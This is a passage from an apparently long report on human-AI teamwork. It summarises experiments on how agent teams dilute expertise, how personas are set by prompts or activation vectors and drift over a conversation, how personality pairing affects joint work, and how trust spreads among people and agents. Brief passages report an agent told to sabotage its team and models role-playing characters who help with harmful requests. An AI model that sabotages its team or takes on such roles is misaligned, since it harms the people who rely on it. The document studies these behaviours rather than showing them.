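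| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The equal vote did worse than the best single model on every test, as in the example with the 90% expert. Teams that discussed the questions came within about two points of the best model on four tests and fell well behind only in mathematics. With 100 questions per test, a difference of two points could easily be chance.

The loss of up to 41.1% occurred in teams that did not know who the expert was, although the abstract and conclusion suggest that it also occurred in teams that did. By the same measure, teams that knew the expert lost between 3.7% and 24.2%, and on four tests they scored higher than the best single model. A real team could not count on this advantage, because the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which models had performed best on it.

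The ranking exercises are therefore stronger evidence that agents dilute expertise, although their agents used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes the compromises, but they did not compare such models with versions that lacked this training. They also contrast their agents with human teams from earlier research, which performed as well as their expert once they knew who it was, but the study itself included no human teams.

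Naming the experts did make a large difference in one version of the student president exercise, a hidden profile in which each agent had private information about a different candidate. The team's errors were 66% larger than those of a single agent with all the information when the agents didn't know who knew what, and 17% larger when they did. The second figure has a standard error of about 18 points, so there may have been no gap left. Naming the experts barely helped in the Moon exercise, where the gap fell from 113% to 110%. This may be because agents can pass on a private fact about a candidate fairly easily, but have much more to negotiate when they rank fifteen items.

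One advantage of compromise was that it protected the team from sabotage. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's performance hardly suffered. A team that always defers to its named expert would lose this protection if the expert were mistaken or working against the team.

### What people gain from an AI member

For several years, the main evidence on people working with AI was a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, cite its finding that people with AI did better on average than people alone. It also found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. The experiments were published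 between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them tested systems that gave a prediction or recommendation, not agents that could join a discussion.

#### Technical and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a 2024 experiment with 791 Procter & Gamble employees who develop product ideas for a living. The researchers randomly assigned them to develop an idea alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Evaluators rated the quality of each proposal without knowing which condition it came from.

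Pairs without AI scored about 6% higher than individuals without AI. Individuals with AI and pairs with AI both scored about 10% higher than individuals without it. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. But giving AI to a pair produced no statistically significant gain in average quality (p = 0.24), so there is little sign that the benefits of AI and a second person combined.

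The chatbot also made the two professions' proposals more alike. When people worked alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. This did not appear to lower quality, which depended little on how technical a solution was.

Without AI, pairs tended to write proposals that were either technical or commercial, probably because one person's view dominated. With AI, more of their proposals fell in between, and the bimodality coefficient dropped from 0.564 to 0.482. Statisticians often take values above about 0.555 as a sign of two clusters, so the split without AI was only just above that threshold.

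The result is encouraging for early product ideas, which benefit from a wider view, but it doesn't show that commercial staff had learned to check technical claims. In the flood-response team, a residents' representative could use an agent to write a convincing paragraph about the embankment, and the hospital staff might be unable to tell it from an engineer's assessment. If members of all three groups consult the same agent before voting, their judgments may also no longer be independent.

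Generating ideas and choosing between them seem to require different kinds of help. Each participant or pair first produced five ideas and then developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for pairs with AI. The final proposals were still better with AI because the ideas were better to begin with. Participants may not have used the chatbot to choose between ideas.

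#### Better text and worse pictures

Ju and Aral's experiment shows how an agent's skill can vary within a single job. They assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, much like a human partner.

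People working with an agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people working in human pairs. A human pair still made about a third more advertisements in total than one person with an agent. Because no one worked alone, the experiment can't show how much the agent added or whether a pair did better than its better member would have done alone.

Independent raters scored the text from human-AI pairs 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their pictures 0.14 points lower. When people left more of the writing to the agent, the text was better but the pictures were not. An average rating of the agent would hide this difference, so a team should rate skills by task. The picture results date from October 2024, and a newer agent might do better.

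The advertisements written with an agent were also more alike. Ju and Aral then showed about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them some 4.9 million times. Advertisements with better text got slightly more clicks, but overall, those from the two kinds of pair performed about equally well.

#### An agent that looks up missing facts

A more recent experiment, *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), tested a single agent in group discussions. Groups of four or five baseball fans forecast 34 games by text chat. For half of the forecasts, the agent followed the conversation, detected when the group lacked relevant information, searched the web, and posted a short message with its source. It was designed to provide facts and reasons without choosing a winner.

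Groups with the agent picked the winner in 42 of 55 forecasts (76%), compared with 33 of 55 (60%) for groups without it. Their average error, which also took the margin of victory into account, was 25% lower. One group discussing a game between San Francisco and Boston doubted San Francisco's pitcher until the agent reported that he had played well recently. The group still favored Boston, but by a smaller margin, and Boston won by two runs.

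The agent made no clear difference when groups predicted whether the total number of runs would be above or below a bookmaker's figure. The groups were right 41% of the time with the agent and 45% without it. Schumann and colleagues suggest that an agent's facts help only people who already know enough to use them. This is plausible, but the difference between the two kinds of question was only borderline significant (p = 0.059). Three of the four researchers also work for Unanimous AI, which provides the chat platform and the agents.

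The agent in this experiment worked on a problem like the hidden profile, except that the missing facts were on the web rather than in a member's head. A search agent can't find the seepage that one engineer noticed an hour ago unless somebody asks her. The researchers also did not compare each group with its best forecaster or with the agent working alone.

None of these experiments shows that a team of several people and several agents can beat its best member. They suggest that agents are good at adding missing facts and options, and that teams are bad at giving the right weight to whoever knows most.

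### Rules for using expertise

**The flood-response team should keep a register of tested skills.** It should record how well each person and each agent performs on each type of question, such as water levels, travel times and the risks of moving patients. Past floods can provide test questions. An agent may come with a machine-readable description of its skills, but the team should test those claims too.

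A short test can make someone look like an expert by luck. Suppose fourteen members each answer ten questions, and each has a 60% chance of getting any question right. The chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right is 49%. With twenty questions and the same 90% standard, it falls to about 5%. The register should show how many questions each score is based on, and the team should retest an agent whenever its model changes. Where no test is possible, the team can rely on training and experience, but it should mark the skill as untested.

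**Members should write down their judgments before the discussion.** Each should note an answer, how certain they are, and any relevant fact the others may not have. The answers help preserve independent opinions, and the facts address the hidden profile, which votes alone can't solve. People should write theirs before they see an agent's answer. The discussion can then start with the facts that only one member listed. This is not enough by itself. Pappu and colleagues also collected individual answers first, and their agents still compromised.

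**The team should name an expert for each question.** No single expert can answer "Should we evacuate tonight?", because the answer depends partly on which risks the team is willing to accept. But the team can ask an engineer when the road will flood, a nurse how long it will take to move the ventilated patients, and a residents' representative how many households need a bus. It should choose these people from the register before it knows their answers, so that nobody can pick an expert for agreeing with them.

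The expert's answer should then stand unless someone points to a specific error or a fact the expert did not have. Merely telling the agents to respect the expert did not work in the Moon exercise, so the team should record the expert's answer instead of asking the group to agree on a number. The critic should check the evidence behind the expert's answer. If the engineer says the road will flood at midnight, the critic should ask which gauge she used and when she last read it, rather than suggest one o'clock as a compromise.

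## What do the agents' personalities change?

The flood-response team needs a critic that keeps asking awkward questions when everyone else likes a plan. Language models are often too agreeable for that, so the team might give the critic a persona, which is the stable manner and traits that an agent gets from prompting or training. Even an agent without special instructions has a persona, because developers first train a language model to continue all kinds of text, which lets it imitate many characters, and then train it to answer as one of them, a helpful assistant.

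Researchers often describe personas with the Big Five, five personality scales that psychologists use for people. This table shows how *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labels the two ends of each scale. The last column adds an example from the flood case.

| Trait | High end | Low end | A planner with a high score might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Inventive | Consistent | suggest moving patients by boat |
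| Conscientiousness | Dependable | Careless | check every vehicle on its list twice |
| Extraversion | Outgoing | Solitary | write often and with enthusiasm |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate | Self-interested | ask permission before it changes a route |
| Neuroticism | Nervous | Calm | keep warning about what could go wrong |

The easiest way to set a trait is to describe it in the agent's prompt. Anyone who can write instructions for the agent can do this.

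### Directions inside the model

Researchers can also change a persona without changing the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is the average difference between the activations when the model shows a trait and when it does not.

To find the vector for "outgoing", Feng and colleagues had a language model write five pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it, and forty questions likely to bring it out. They used half of the questions to build the vector and the other half to test it. They recorded the activations while the model answered under each kind of instruction, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other.

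Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average is (5, 2) for outgoing answers and (2, 2) for reserved ones, the persona vector is the difference, (3, 0). Adding half of it to activations of (1, 4) gives (2.5, 4), which should make the next words more outgoing. Subtracting it should make them more reserved. Researchers can also measure the trait without changing it, by calculating how far the current activations point along the vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses this measure alongside the model's choices, such as how much money it shares with another player.

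Feng and colleagues then added the vectors at different strengths. Another language model rated how strongly the answers expressed each trait, from 0 to 100.

| Trait | Vector subtracted once | No change | Added once | Added twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

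The model became more outgoing very easily. It was already so dependable that the vector didn't make it more so. It stayed unselfish even with the vector at double strength, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its safety training. A team that wants one of its agents to bargain hard for a group may therefore find that a persona changes the agent's tone more than its generosity.

Changing one trait may also change another. Feng and colleagues report that the vectors are roughly independent, so adding those for "outgoing" and "compassionate" produces both traits. But their vector for "nervous" pointed partly in the same direction as the one for "careless", and *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites research that found that the Big Five directions are not independent. Making the forecaster more nervous so that it warns people earlier could also make its predictions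 sloppier.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found such vectors better at detecting traits than at controlling them. Their effect depended heavily on context, and explicit personality descriptions in the prompt overrode them. Changing activations also requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial agents don't have. For a team like this one, persona vectors are probably most useful to a developer, who can use them to check whether further training has accidentally changed an agent's traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this kind of monitoring.

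### How stable is a persona?

Agents' personalities are less consistent than people's. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' scores varied widely when the models repeated a personality test, and that changes in the input affected models far more than they affect people.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes several causes of unstable answers. One is temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, a model gives almost the same answers every time, but this setting may be the least like everyday use. Answers also become less stable as a conversation grows longer, because recent messages start to outweigh earlier ones, and a new version of the model may respond differently to the same prompt. However, the Big Five personality scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, stayed stable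 for about four months across two versions.

Testing an agent in short, separate conversations can miss changes that develop within a longer one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire. Their scores barely differed between conversations, but the scores of four of the five models rose over nine neutral exchanges within one conversation. The flood-response team's critic could similarly pass a test and still become milder over the next twelve hours.

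A model's persona can also shift with the subject of the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from 275 other roles, such as a pirate or a ghost. They followed three openly available models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own awareness.

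The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell along this direction. Each conversation had only one user. In a channel shared by fifteen members, a frightened message from a nurse might affect how the planner answers an engineer a minute later, but the researchers didn't test this.

Lu and colleagues reduced the drift by setting a minimum for the activations along the assistant direction. If the minimum is 2, the method raises a measurement of 1.2 to 2 and leaves one of 2.5 unchanged. In two of the models, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. In the tests for harmful answers, the models had instructions to play characters who would help with harmful requests, which is a more extreme situation than working on bus timetables through a long night.

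#### Traits in a questionnaire and traits in behavior

Even a stable persona may not affect decisions. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve models personality questionnaires and then tested their risk-taking, social bias, honesty and tendency to conform. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction psychologists would expect in people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but only one clearly beat chance.

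Prompting a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply but had almost no effect on whether it gave in to a user. In that test, the model judged a moral dilemma, then saw it again with the user's opposing opinion. So the team would learn very little by asking the critic whether it is critical. The team could instead give it an old evacuation plan with five known errors, along with some praise from other members, and count how many errors it reports.

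### The personality-pairing experiment

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on matching agents to people. It appears to reanalyze the human-AI pairs from Ju and Aral's earlier advertising experiment, so it is not an independent second test. In October 2024, 1,258 Americans took a ten-question Big Five survey and then did the same 40-minute task with an agent. The researchers randomly set each of the agent's five traits to high or low, giving 32 possible personas. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an agent.

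The pairs made 7,266 advertisements. Another 1,168 people rated the text, the picture and how likely they were to click, each on a seven-point scale, with at least three ratings per advertisement. Five human traits and five agent traits give 25 combinations. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance, so Ju and Aral corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Person scoring high on | Agent prompted to be | Reported loss in quality (standard deviations) |
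|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientious | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeable | 0.29 |
| Neuroticism | Conscientious | 0.26 |

A loss of 0.39 standard deviations is nearly 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. The underlying statistic compares how much the agent's conscientiousness mattered at the two ends of the extraversion scale. Most people fall between those ends, so not every outgoing person loses that much.

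Conscientious people did better work with a conscientious agent, and extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted one. People high in openness also wrote better text with a conscientious agent. Ju and Aral conclude that neither similarity nor difference in personality predicts which pairs will work well. They could not have foreseen all of the helpful pairings.

The effects on teamwork were weaker. After the task, participants rated aspects such as communication, effort and mutual support. No single pairing had a statistically significant effect on these ratings after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest differences in the social part of the survey were about 0.20 standard deviations, too small for an experiment of this size to confirm. A person may therefore not be able to tell from how the collaboration feels that the agent's persona is harming the work.

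#### Did the agents push back less?

To look for an explanation, the researchers used a language model to label the chat messages from the three worst pairings. In all three, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and followed directions slightly more than an agent prompted to be low on the same trait. For example, a conscientious agent might polish an outgoing person's weak slogan when it should have suggested a different one.

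This is plausible, but the differences were small, and the researchers did not vary pushback on its own. Compliance also can't easily explain why conscientious people benefited from conscientious agents, unless those agents behaved differently with conscientious people. For agreeableness, Han and colleagues' result is evidence against this explanation, since their agreeable prompt hardly made models more likely to conform. But they tested only one opinion about a dilemma, and small concessions may add up more over 40 minutes of joint work.

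The prompts also changed the agents' language only slightly, with high and low versions of a trait differing by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations. If you compared one random sample from each version, the high version would show more of the trait only about 54% of the time. Either small differences in manner have surprisingly large effects on the work, or the prompts changed something these language measures don't detect.

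#### The test on X

In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran 1,152 of the advertisements on X. Advertisements whose text had earlier been rated one standard deviation higher had a 7.0% higher click rate. Those whose pictures had been rated one standard deviation higher cost 3.9% less per click, a difference of about 30 cents.

Multiplying 7.0% by 0.39 gives the paper's estimate that the worst pairing reduces clicks by about 2.7%, or 27 in every 1,000. The estimate combines two separate results and is not a measured effect of personality on clicks. It also applies an effect on overall quality to a relationship found for text alone.

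Ju and Aral say that the exact effects probably depend on the model and may not extend to other tasks. Their experiment covered only pairs, and they cofounded a company that sells AI personalization. The experiment is good evidence that a persona can affect the quality of joint work, but the table above is not a sound basis for the team to assign agents to engineers.

### A supportive or a challenging teammate

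Two experiments tested agent personas in groups with more than one person. *Out of sync*, the five-week classroom study from Irvine, followed 48 students in 17 teams that chatted for about ten minutes each week. Nine teams had an agent that challenged quick agreement with what-if questions. The other eight had a supportive agent that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions, but could not propose solutions.

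The students used more social words with the supportive agent from the first session, although this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.095). Their ratings of the agent's helpfulness changed from session to session and rose when it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the course did not predict these ratings.

The students' views of their team's collaboration changed most slowly. Teams with the supportive agent rated collaboration lower than the other teams did at first and higher by the end, even though they rated their agent as less helpful in every session. Some students called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". A test after one week would have favored the challenging agent on both measures.

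The crossover is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers four sessions, because the researchers left out one with a technical fault and another with a much longer task prompt. They measured collaboration by averaging three survey questions, which had a reliability of 0.64, below the usual minimum of 0.70. Every team had an agent, so the study can't show that either persona improved collaboration. The teams that found their agent least helpful tended to improve the most, so students may have grown closer by putting up with an irritating agent.

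#### Personas that nobody noticed

*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, from December 2025, was much larger but lasted only ten minutes per group. Its 905 participants worked in groups of three on a survival ranking, an ethical dilemma or a movie plot. Some groups included one or two agents with a supportive or contrarian persona. The researchers did not tell participants that AI might be involved, so the study shows how a persona works when people don't know it is artificial.

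Participants identified 30.8% of the AI members as AI and mistook 27.6% of the people for AI, so they were close to guessing. Even so, in groups of two people and one agent, a contrarian agent lowered psychological safety (people's belief that they can take risks and raise problems in a team) by 0.67 standard deviations and discussion quality by 0.86, compared with all-human groups. A supportive agent raised discussion quality by 0.59 and had no clear effect on psychological safety. Raters scored the chat transcripts, so the agents' own messages may have contributed directly to these differences.

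The contrarian agent's one advantage was that it helped participants improve their own rankings after the survival discussion. Those in groups with two people and a contrarian agent improved by roughly 0.85 standard deviations more than those in all-human groups. But people who worked with two supportive agents also improved by 0.62 standard deviations more than those in all-human groups, so disagreement was not the only thing that helped.

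The contrarian persona disagreed in an unpleasant way, with messages that were more negative in tone and more moralizing than people's. The flood-response team needs only the disagreement, so its critic could write "Which gauge does this figure come from?" instead of "You are being careless with people's lives". The loss of positive language explained part of the drop in discussion quality, but the researchers' language measures explained little of the drop in safety. A polite critic might therefore still make people reluctant to speak, and the team should ask them whether it does.

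### From one partner to a team

A persona that suits one person can harm a colleague's work. Suppose an AI planner with a conscientious persona improves the work of seven team members by 0.2 standard deviations and worsens that of the other five by 0.4. The average change is (7 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.4) ÷ 12, or −0.05. Most members would be right to vote for this persona, even though it makes the team slightly worse off overall. The real effects might not add up this way, because members also react to how the planner treats their colleagues.

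The planner could use a different manner with each person in private and a neutral one in the shared channel. This would avoid the need for a compromise, but it would create twelve versions of the planner. Two people who compare their messages might then disagree about how urgent the situation is because the planner worded those messages differently.

Each agent can also have its own persona. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* put one person in a group with a supportive agent and a contrarian agent. Some of these groups had among the highest typical scores for discussion quality, but no difference from all-human groups was statistically significant after correction. Only 90 people took part in this condition, 30 for each task, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

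Different personas can make ideas more varied. Ju and Aral cite a 2026 study by Wan and Kalman, in which ideas became similar when everyone worked with an identically prompted AI, and varied personas removed this effect. Varied personas could therefore help the team think of more ways to move patients. But three personas on one model share its training, so they may still make the same mistakes when they judge whether a road will flood. Han and colleagues' results also suggest that a prompt can change how a model describes itself without changing its decisions much.

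Before the team counts two personas as separate voters, it can check whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose it gives both 100 questions from past floods, and each gets 30 wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be wrong on about nine of the same questions (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). If they are both wrong on 27, the second persona adds almost no independent judgment, even though it sounds different. In that case, the team would do better to run the critic on another company's model and repeat the test.

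### Tailoring or flattery?

One argument for tailoring agents' personalities to the people they work with is that it takes little effort. In Ju and Aral's experiment, a short description in the prompt was enough to affect the quality of the finished work, and their results suggest that giving everyone the same persona leaves some people with an unsuitable partner. OpenAI already lets ChatGPT users choose personalities such as Cynic, Listener and Nerd.

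The danger is that people will choose the agent they find most pleasant. The three worst pairings all involved agents that questioned their partners less, and the teamwork ratings did not clearly show that these pairings were poor. The students found the challenging agent more helpful, so people don't always prefer flattery. But a tired liaison may well switch to an agent that doesn't object to her bus plan.

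Ju and Aral instead assigned personas at random and judged them by the quality of the advertisements. The flood-response team could do something similar in exercises before the flood season, comparing personas by how many errors remain in the finished plans. With only twelve people, it could detect a large difference at best, so it should start with a plain persona for everyone and change it only for a good reason.

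An agent's figures, stated confidence and warnings should be the same for everyone, whatever its manner. The forecaster may write "I'm sorry, this is bad news" to a residents' representative and send an engineer only a number, but both should learn that it expects 4.2 meters by midnight. Neither should be able to turn off that warning by choosing a friendlier agent.

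## How does trust form and spread among many people and agents?

The forecaster predicts 4.2 meters by midnight, and a hospital doctor must decide whether that is a reason to start moving patients. She has seen ten of its forecasts, six good and four bad. An engineer who has worked with it for longer speaks highly of it. Her trust in the forecaster will depend on both the forecasts she has seen and what the engineer tells her.

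Trust is the belief that another team member will help you reach a goal, when you can't be sure they will and have something to lose. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this belief from reliance, which is a behavior. The doctor might doubt the forecast and still act on it because she has no other. The paper also distinguishes distrust from a lack of trust. A nurse who met the planner an hour ago may lack trust in it because she doesn't know what to think of it yet. She would distrust it if she believed it worked against her patients.

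A team member's trustworthiness is how far that member does what others may expect of it. A common model from organizational psychology divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting good things for the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts). *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) uses capability, predictability and integrity for robots. Under either model, a planner that produced excellent timetables but secretly put one group's buses first would not be trustworthy.

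Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the trusted member is at the task at hand. Suppose the forecaster is right 90% of the time about the river and 60% of the time about a small stream behind the hospital. If the doctor expects it to be right 60% of the time about both, her trust is calibrated for the stream but too low for the river, so she may ignore good warnings about the river. If she expects it to be right 90% of the time about both, her trust is too high for the stream, and she may leave an ambulance parked where the stream will flood.

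These percentages make the comparison look more exact than it is. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, and Tielman and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to compare such a rating with a measure of an agent's performance. Someone who marks 0.6 on a trust scale may not mean that she expects six correct forecasts out of ten.

### Trust in a member and trust in the team

Two members can also trust each other to different degrees. For example, the doctor can trust the engineer more than he trusts her. Each pair therefore has two relations of trust, so the flood-response team's 105 pairs have 210.

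| Direction | Relations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 132 | A nurse relies on an engineer's inspection of the underpass. |
| Person to agent | 36 | The doctor relies on the forecaster's water level. |
| Agent to person | 36 | The planner relies on a residents' representative's count of households without a car. |
| Agent to agent | 6 | The planner builds its routes on the forecaster's predictions. |

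Each member can also trust or distrust the team as a whole. In *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams* (2024), Prada, Homan and van Kleef argue that this trust depends less on the members' qualities than on how the team works, including its leadership, its cohesion, and how it assigns tasks and makes decisions.

A team can be more or less reliable than its individual members. If four members must each do their part correctly and each is right 90% of the time, the team succeeds only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), assuming their errors are independent. The doctor could then trust all four members and still have good reason to doubt the team. But if the forecaster is wrong 10% of the time and the critic catches 80% of its errors, errors remain in only 2% of forecasts, so the doctor can trust the checked forecast more than she trusts the forecaster.

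Computer scientists need a definition of trust that a program can compute. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, 2026) treats trust in a team as an aggregate of its members' beliefs about one another, about pairs of members and about the team itself. The flood-response team has 105 pairs, each with 13 other members who might trust it, so beliefs about pairs alone would add 1,365 relations. No team can ask about all of these during a flood. An average of everyone's trust in everyone else could not replace them, because it would be the same with or without the critic's check. A direct question such as "Would you act on the team's decision tonight?" is probably more useful.

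### The Trust Inference and Propagation model

Guo and colleagues developed their Trust Inference and Propagation model for teams of several people and several robots. It predicts how a person's trust in a robot changes after direct experience (working with the robot) and after indirect experience (hearing about it from a colleague).

The model describes each person's trust in each robot with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is. Its shape depends on α, the number of units of positive experience, and β, the number of units of negative experience. The model's best single estimate of trust is the average of the curve, α ÷ (α + β). The doctor has 6 positive and 4 negative units, so her trust in the forecaster is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60.

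The two numbers also show how settled her opinion is. A colleague with 60 positive and 40 negative units would have the same average trust but a much narrower curve, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 compared with 0.15 for the doctor.

After direct experience, the model multiplies the robot's success by a gain factor and adds the result to α. It multiplies the robot's failure by a loss factor and adds that to β. Suppose the doctor's gain factor is 1 and her loss factor is 2. One good forecast raises her trust to 7 ÷ 11, or 0.64, while one bad forecast lowers it to 6 ÷ 12, or 0.50. The factors can differ from person to person, so the same failure may lower one person's trust far more than another's.

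A colleague's report works through the difference between his trust and hers:

- If he reports more trust than she has, α grows by gain factor × her trust in him × the difference.
- If he reports less, β grows by loss factor × her trust in him × the difference.

These factors are separate from the ones for direct experience. In the following example, the doctor's trust in the engineer is 0.8, and her factors for reports are 2 for gains and 4 for losses.

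| | The engineer reports 0.9 | The engineer reports 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from her 0.60 | 0.3 higher | 0.3 lower |
| New experience | 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48 positive units | 4 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.96 negative units |
| Her new trust | 6.48 ÷ 10.48 ≈ 0.62 | 6 ÷ 10.96 ≈ 0.55 |

Both changes are small because she already has ten units of her own. The good report would raise the trust of the colleague with 100 units only from 0.600 to 0.602. In the model, newcomers are therefore the easiest members to influence, and a team that forms for one flood consists mostly of newcomers.

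#### The test with two drones

Guo and colleagues tested the model with the 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Over the 15 sessions, the model's average errors for the two drones were 0.057 and 0.082 on a trust scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only direct experience had errors of 0.085 and 0.107, so including the colleague's reports reduced the errors by about 33% and 23%.

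The improvement suggests that people adjust their trust in a machine because of what a partner says about it. But part of it may come from the full model's extra adjustable factors, which can help any model fit the data. *Enabling Team of Teams* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), a later version of the paper, also describes 15 pairs and reuses some of the text, so it doesn't count as a replication. In a pair, each person hears from only one colleague, so the experiment can't show what happens when eleven colleagues report on the same agent, some repeating what others told them.

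### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people report their trust truthfully. In the flood-response team, a residents' representative who wants more buses might say that the planner is unreliable because its plan favors the hospital. Discounting her report by the doctor's trust in her doesn't solve this, because even if that trust is only 0.1, the report still lowers the doctor's trust in the planner, though by less. The model can't represent a listener who thinks she always complains about the planner and so adjusts her report upward.

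Another assumption is that a single score can describe trust in a robot. Suppose the engineer has asked the forecaster only about the river and honestly reports a trust score of 0.9. The doctor needs to know about the stream behind the hospital, where the forecaster is right 60% of the time. Her score of 0.60 was already correct for the stream, and the engineer's honest report makes it less accurate.

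The score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The engineer reports 0.9 whether he has checked ten forecasts and found nine correct or checked 1,000 and found 900 correct, and the formula changes the doctor's trust by the same amount in both cases.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

These omissions matter more when people pass reports on. Suppose the engineer tells three other engineers that he trusts the forecaster at 0.9. They have never used it, so they adopt his figure, and all four mention it to the doctor. If she trusts each of them at 0.8 and treats their reports as independent, her trust rises from 0.60 to 0.66, although one report would have raised it only to 0.62. Ten such reports would raise it to 0.71, even though nobody had checked any new forecasts.

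Even two people can create what looks like new evidence by talking to each other. Suppose the engineer has 9 positive units and 1 negative unit, uses the same factors as the doctor, and trusts her as much as she trusts him. If they exchange scores, her trust rises to 0.62 and his falls to 0.82. Both also end up with more than ten units of experience, as if they had checked more forecasts.

Agents could make this worse, because an agent can send one report to twelve people at once. If the planner calls the forecaster reliable, each person may hear it from the planner and then again from several colleagues. It is easy to remember where an opinion came from in a pair, but in a team of fifteen, the doctor cannot tell four independent opinions from one that reached her four times unless each colleague says what their opinion is based on.

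### Later experiments with people and machines

According to the model, people should give more weight to reports from colleagues they trust more. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) partly tests this in an experiment with 64 participants. Pairs of friends and pairs of strangers looked for threats over 15 sessions with two drones of different reliability. Participants rated their trust in the drone they had worked with and in the one they knew only through their partner.

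Trust in the drones spread both between friends and between strangers. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but there was no significant difference in how far trust in a drone spread. This does not fit well with the idea that the doctor's general trust in the engineer determines how much she learns from him. People may trust a friend in general without assuming that the friend is a good judge of drones.

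The result doesn't refute the model, however, because the predicted difference might be too small to detect. With the numbers from the worked case, a good report would raise the doctor's trust to about 0.62 if she trusted the engineer at 0.9, and to 0.61 if she trusted him at 0.6. A bad report would lower it to 0.54 or 0.56, respectively. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are hard to detect with 32 pairs.

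Chung and colleagues studied 30 teams, each with two people and two agents. The people searched for blocks of a target color and told the agents to move them to a drop zone. The two agents were either both 100% reliable, both 50% reliable, or one of each. After each of ten trials, participants rated their trust in each teammate and in the team.

Teams that finished faster had more trust in the team as a whole, and their members' trust ratings agreed more closely. Their human members also communicated in more similar and effective ways. It is unclear whether trust made these teams faster. Reliable agents can both speed up the work and raise trust, and finishing quickly gives people a good reason to rate their trust highly.

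Measuring agreement is still useful, because an average can hide a conflict. If two people rate their trust in an agent at 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, the same as if both had rated it 0.5, but they will probably argue about whether to follow its advice. Agreement doesn't make trust calibrated, though, since two people who both fully trust an agent that is 50% reliable agree perfectly but trust it too much.

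A machine's failure doesn't necessarily damage trust between the people who work with it. In an experiment with 23 search-and-rescue teams, each with two people and a robot navigator, people lost trust in an unreliable robot but not in each other. This may not hold if someone has vouched for the agent. If the flood-response team's engineer praises the forecaster and it then fails, the doctor may doubt his judgment too. The original propagation formula doesn't account for this, because it updates her trust in the forecaster but not in the engineer.

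#### Trust models that assign tasks

Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied models of trust to larger teams in *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, using them to assign tasks in teams of two people and two robots, five of each, and ten of each. They compared their model with five others, including one by Guo and colleagues, and with a method that ignored trust. They report that their model increased the share of successful tasks and reduced errors and completion times.

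Their model updates trust according to the difference between what people expected and what the robot did. A robot that succeeds 70% of the time gains trust from someone who expected 50% and loses trust from someone who expected 90%. The model can also pool trust across members, which could save time in a team of twenty because not everybody has to test every robot. But the team needs a record of where each judgment came from, or it will again count some evidence twice.

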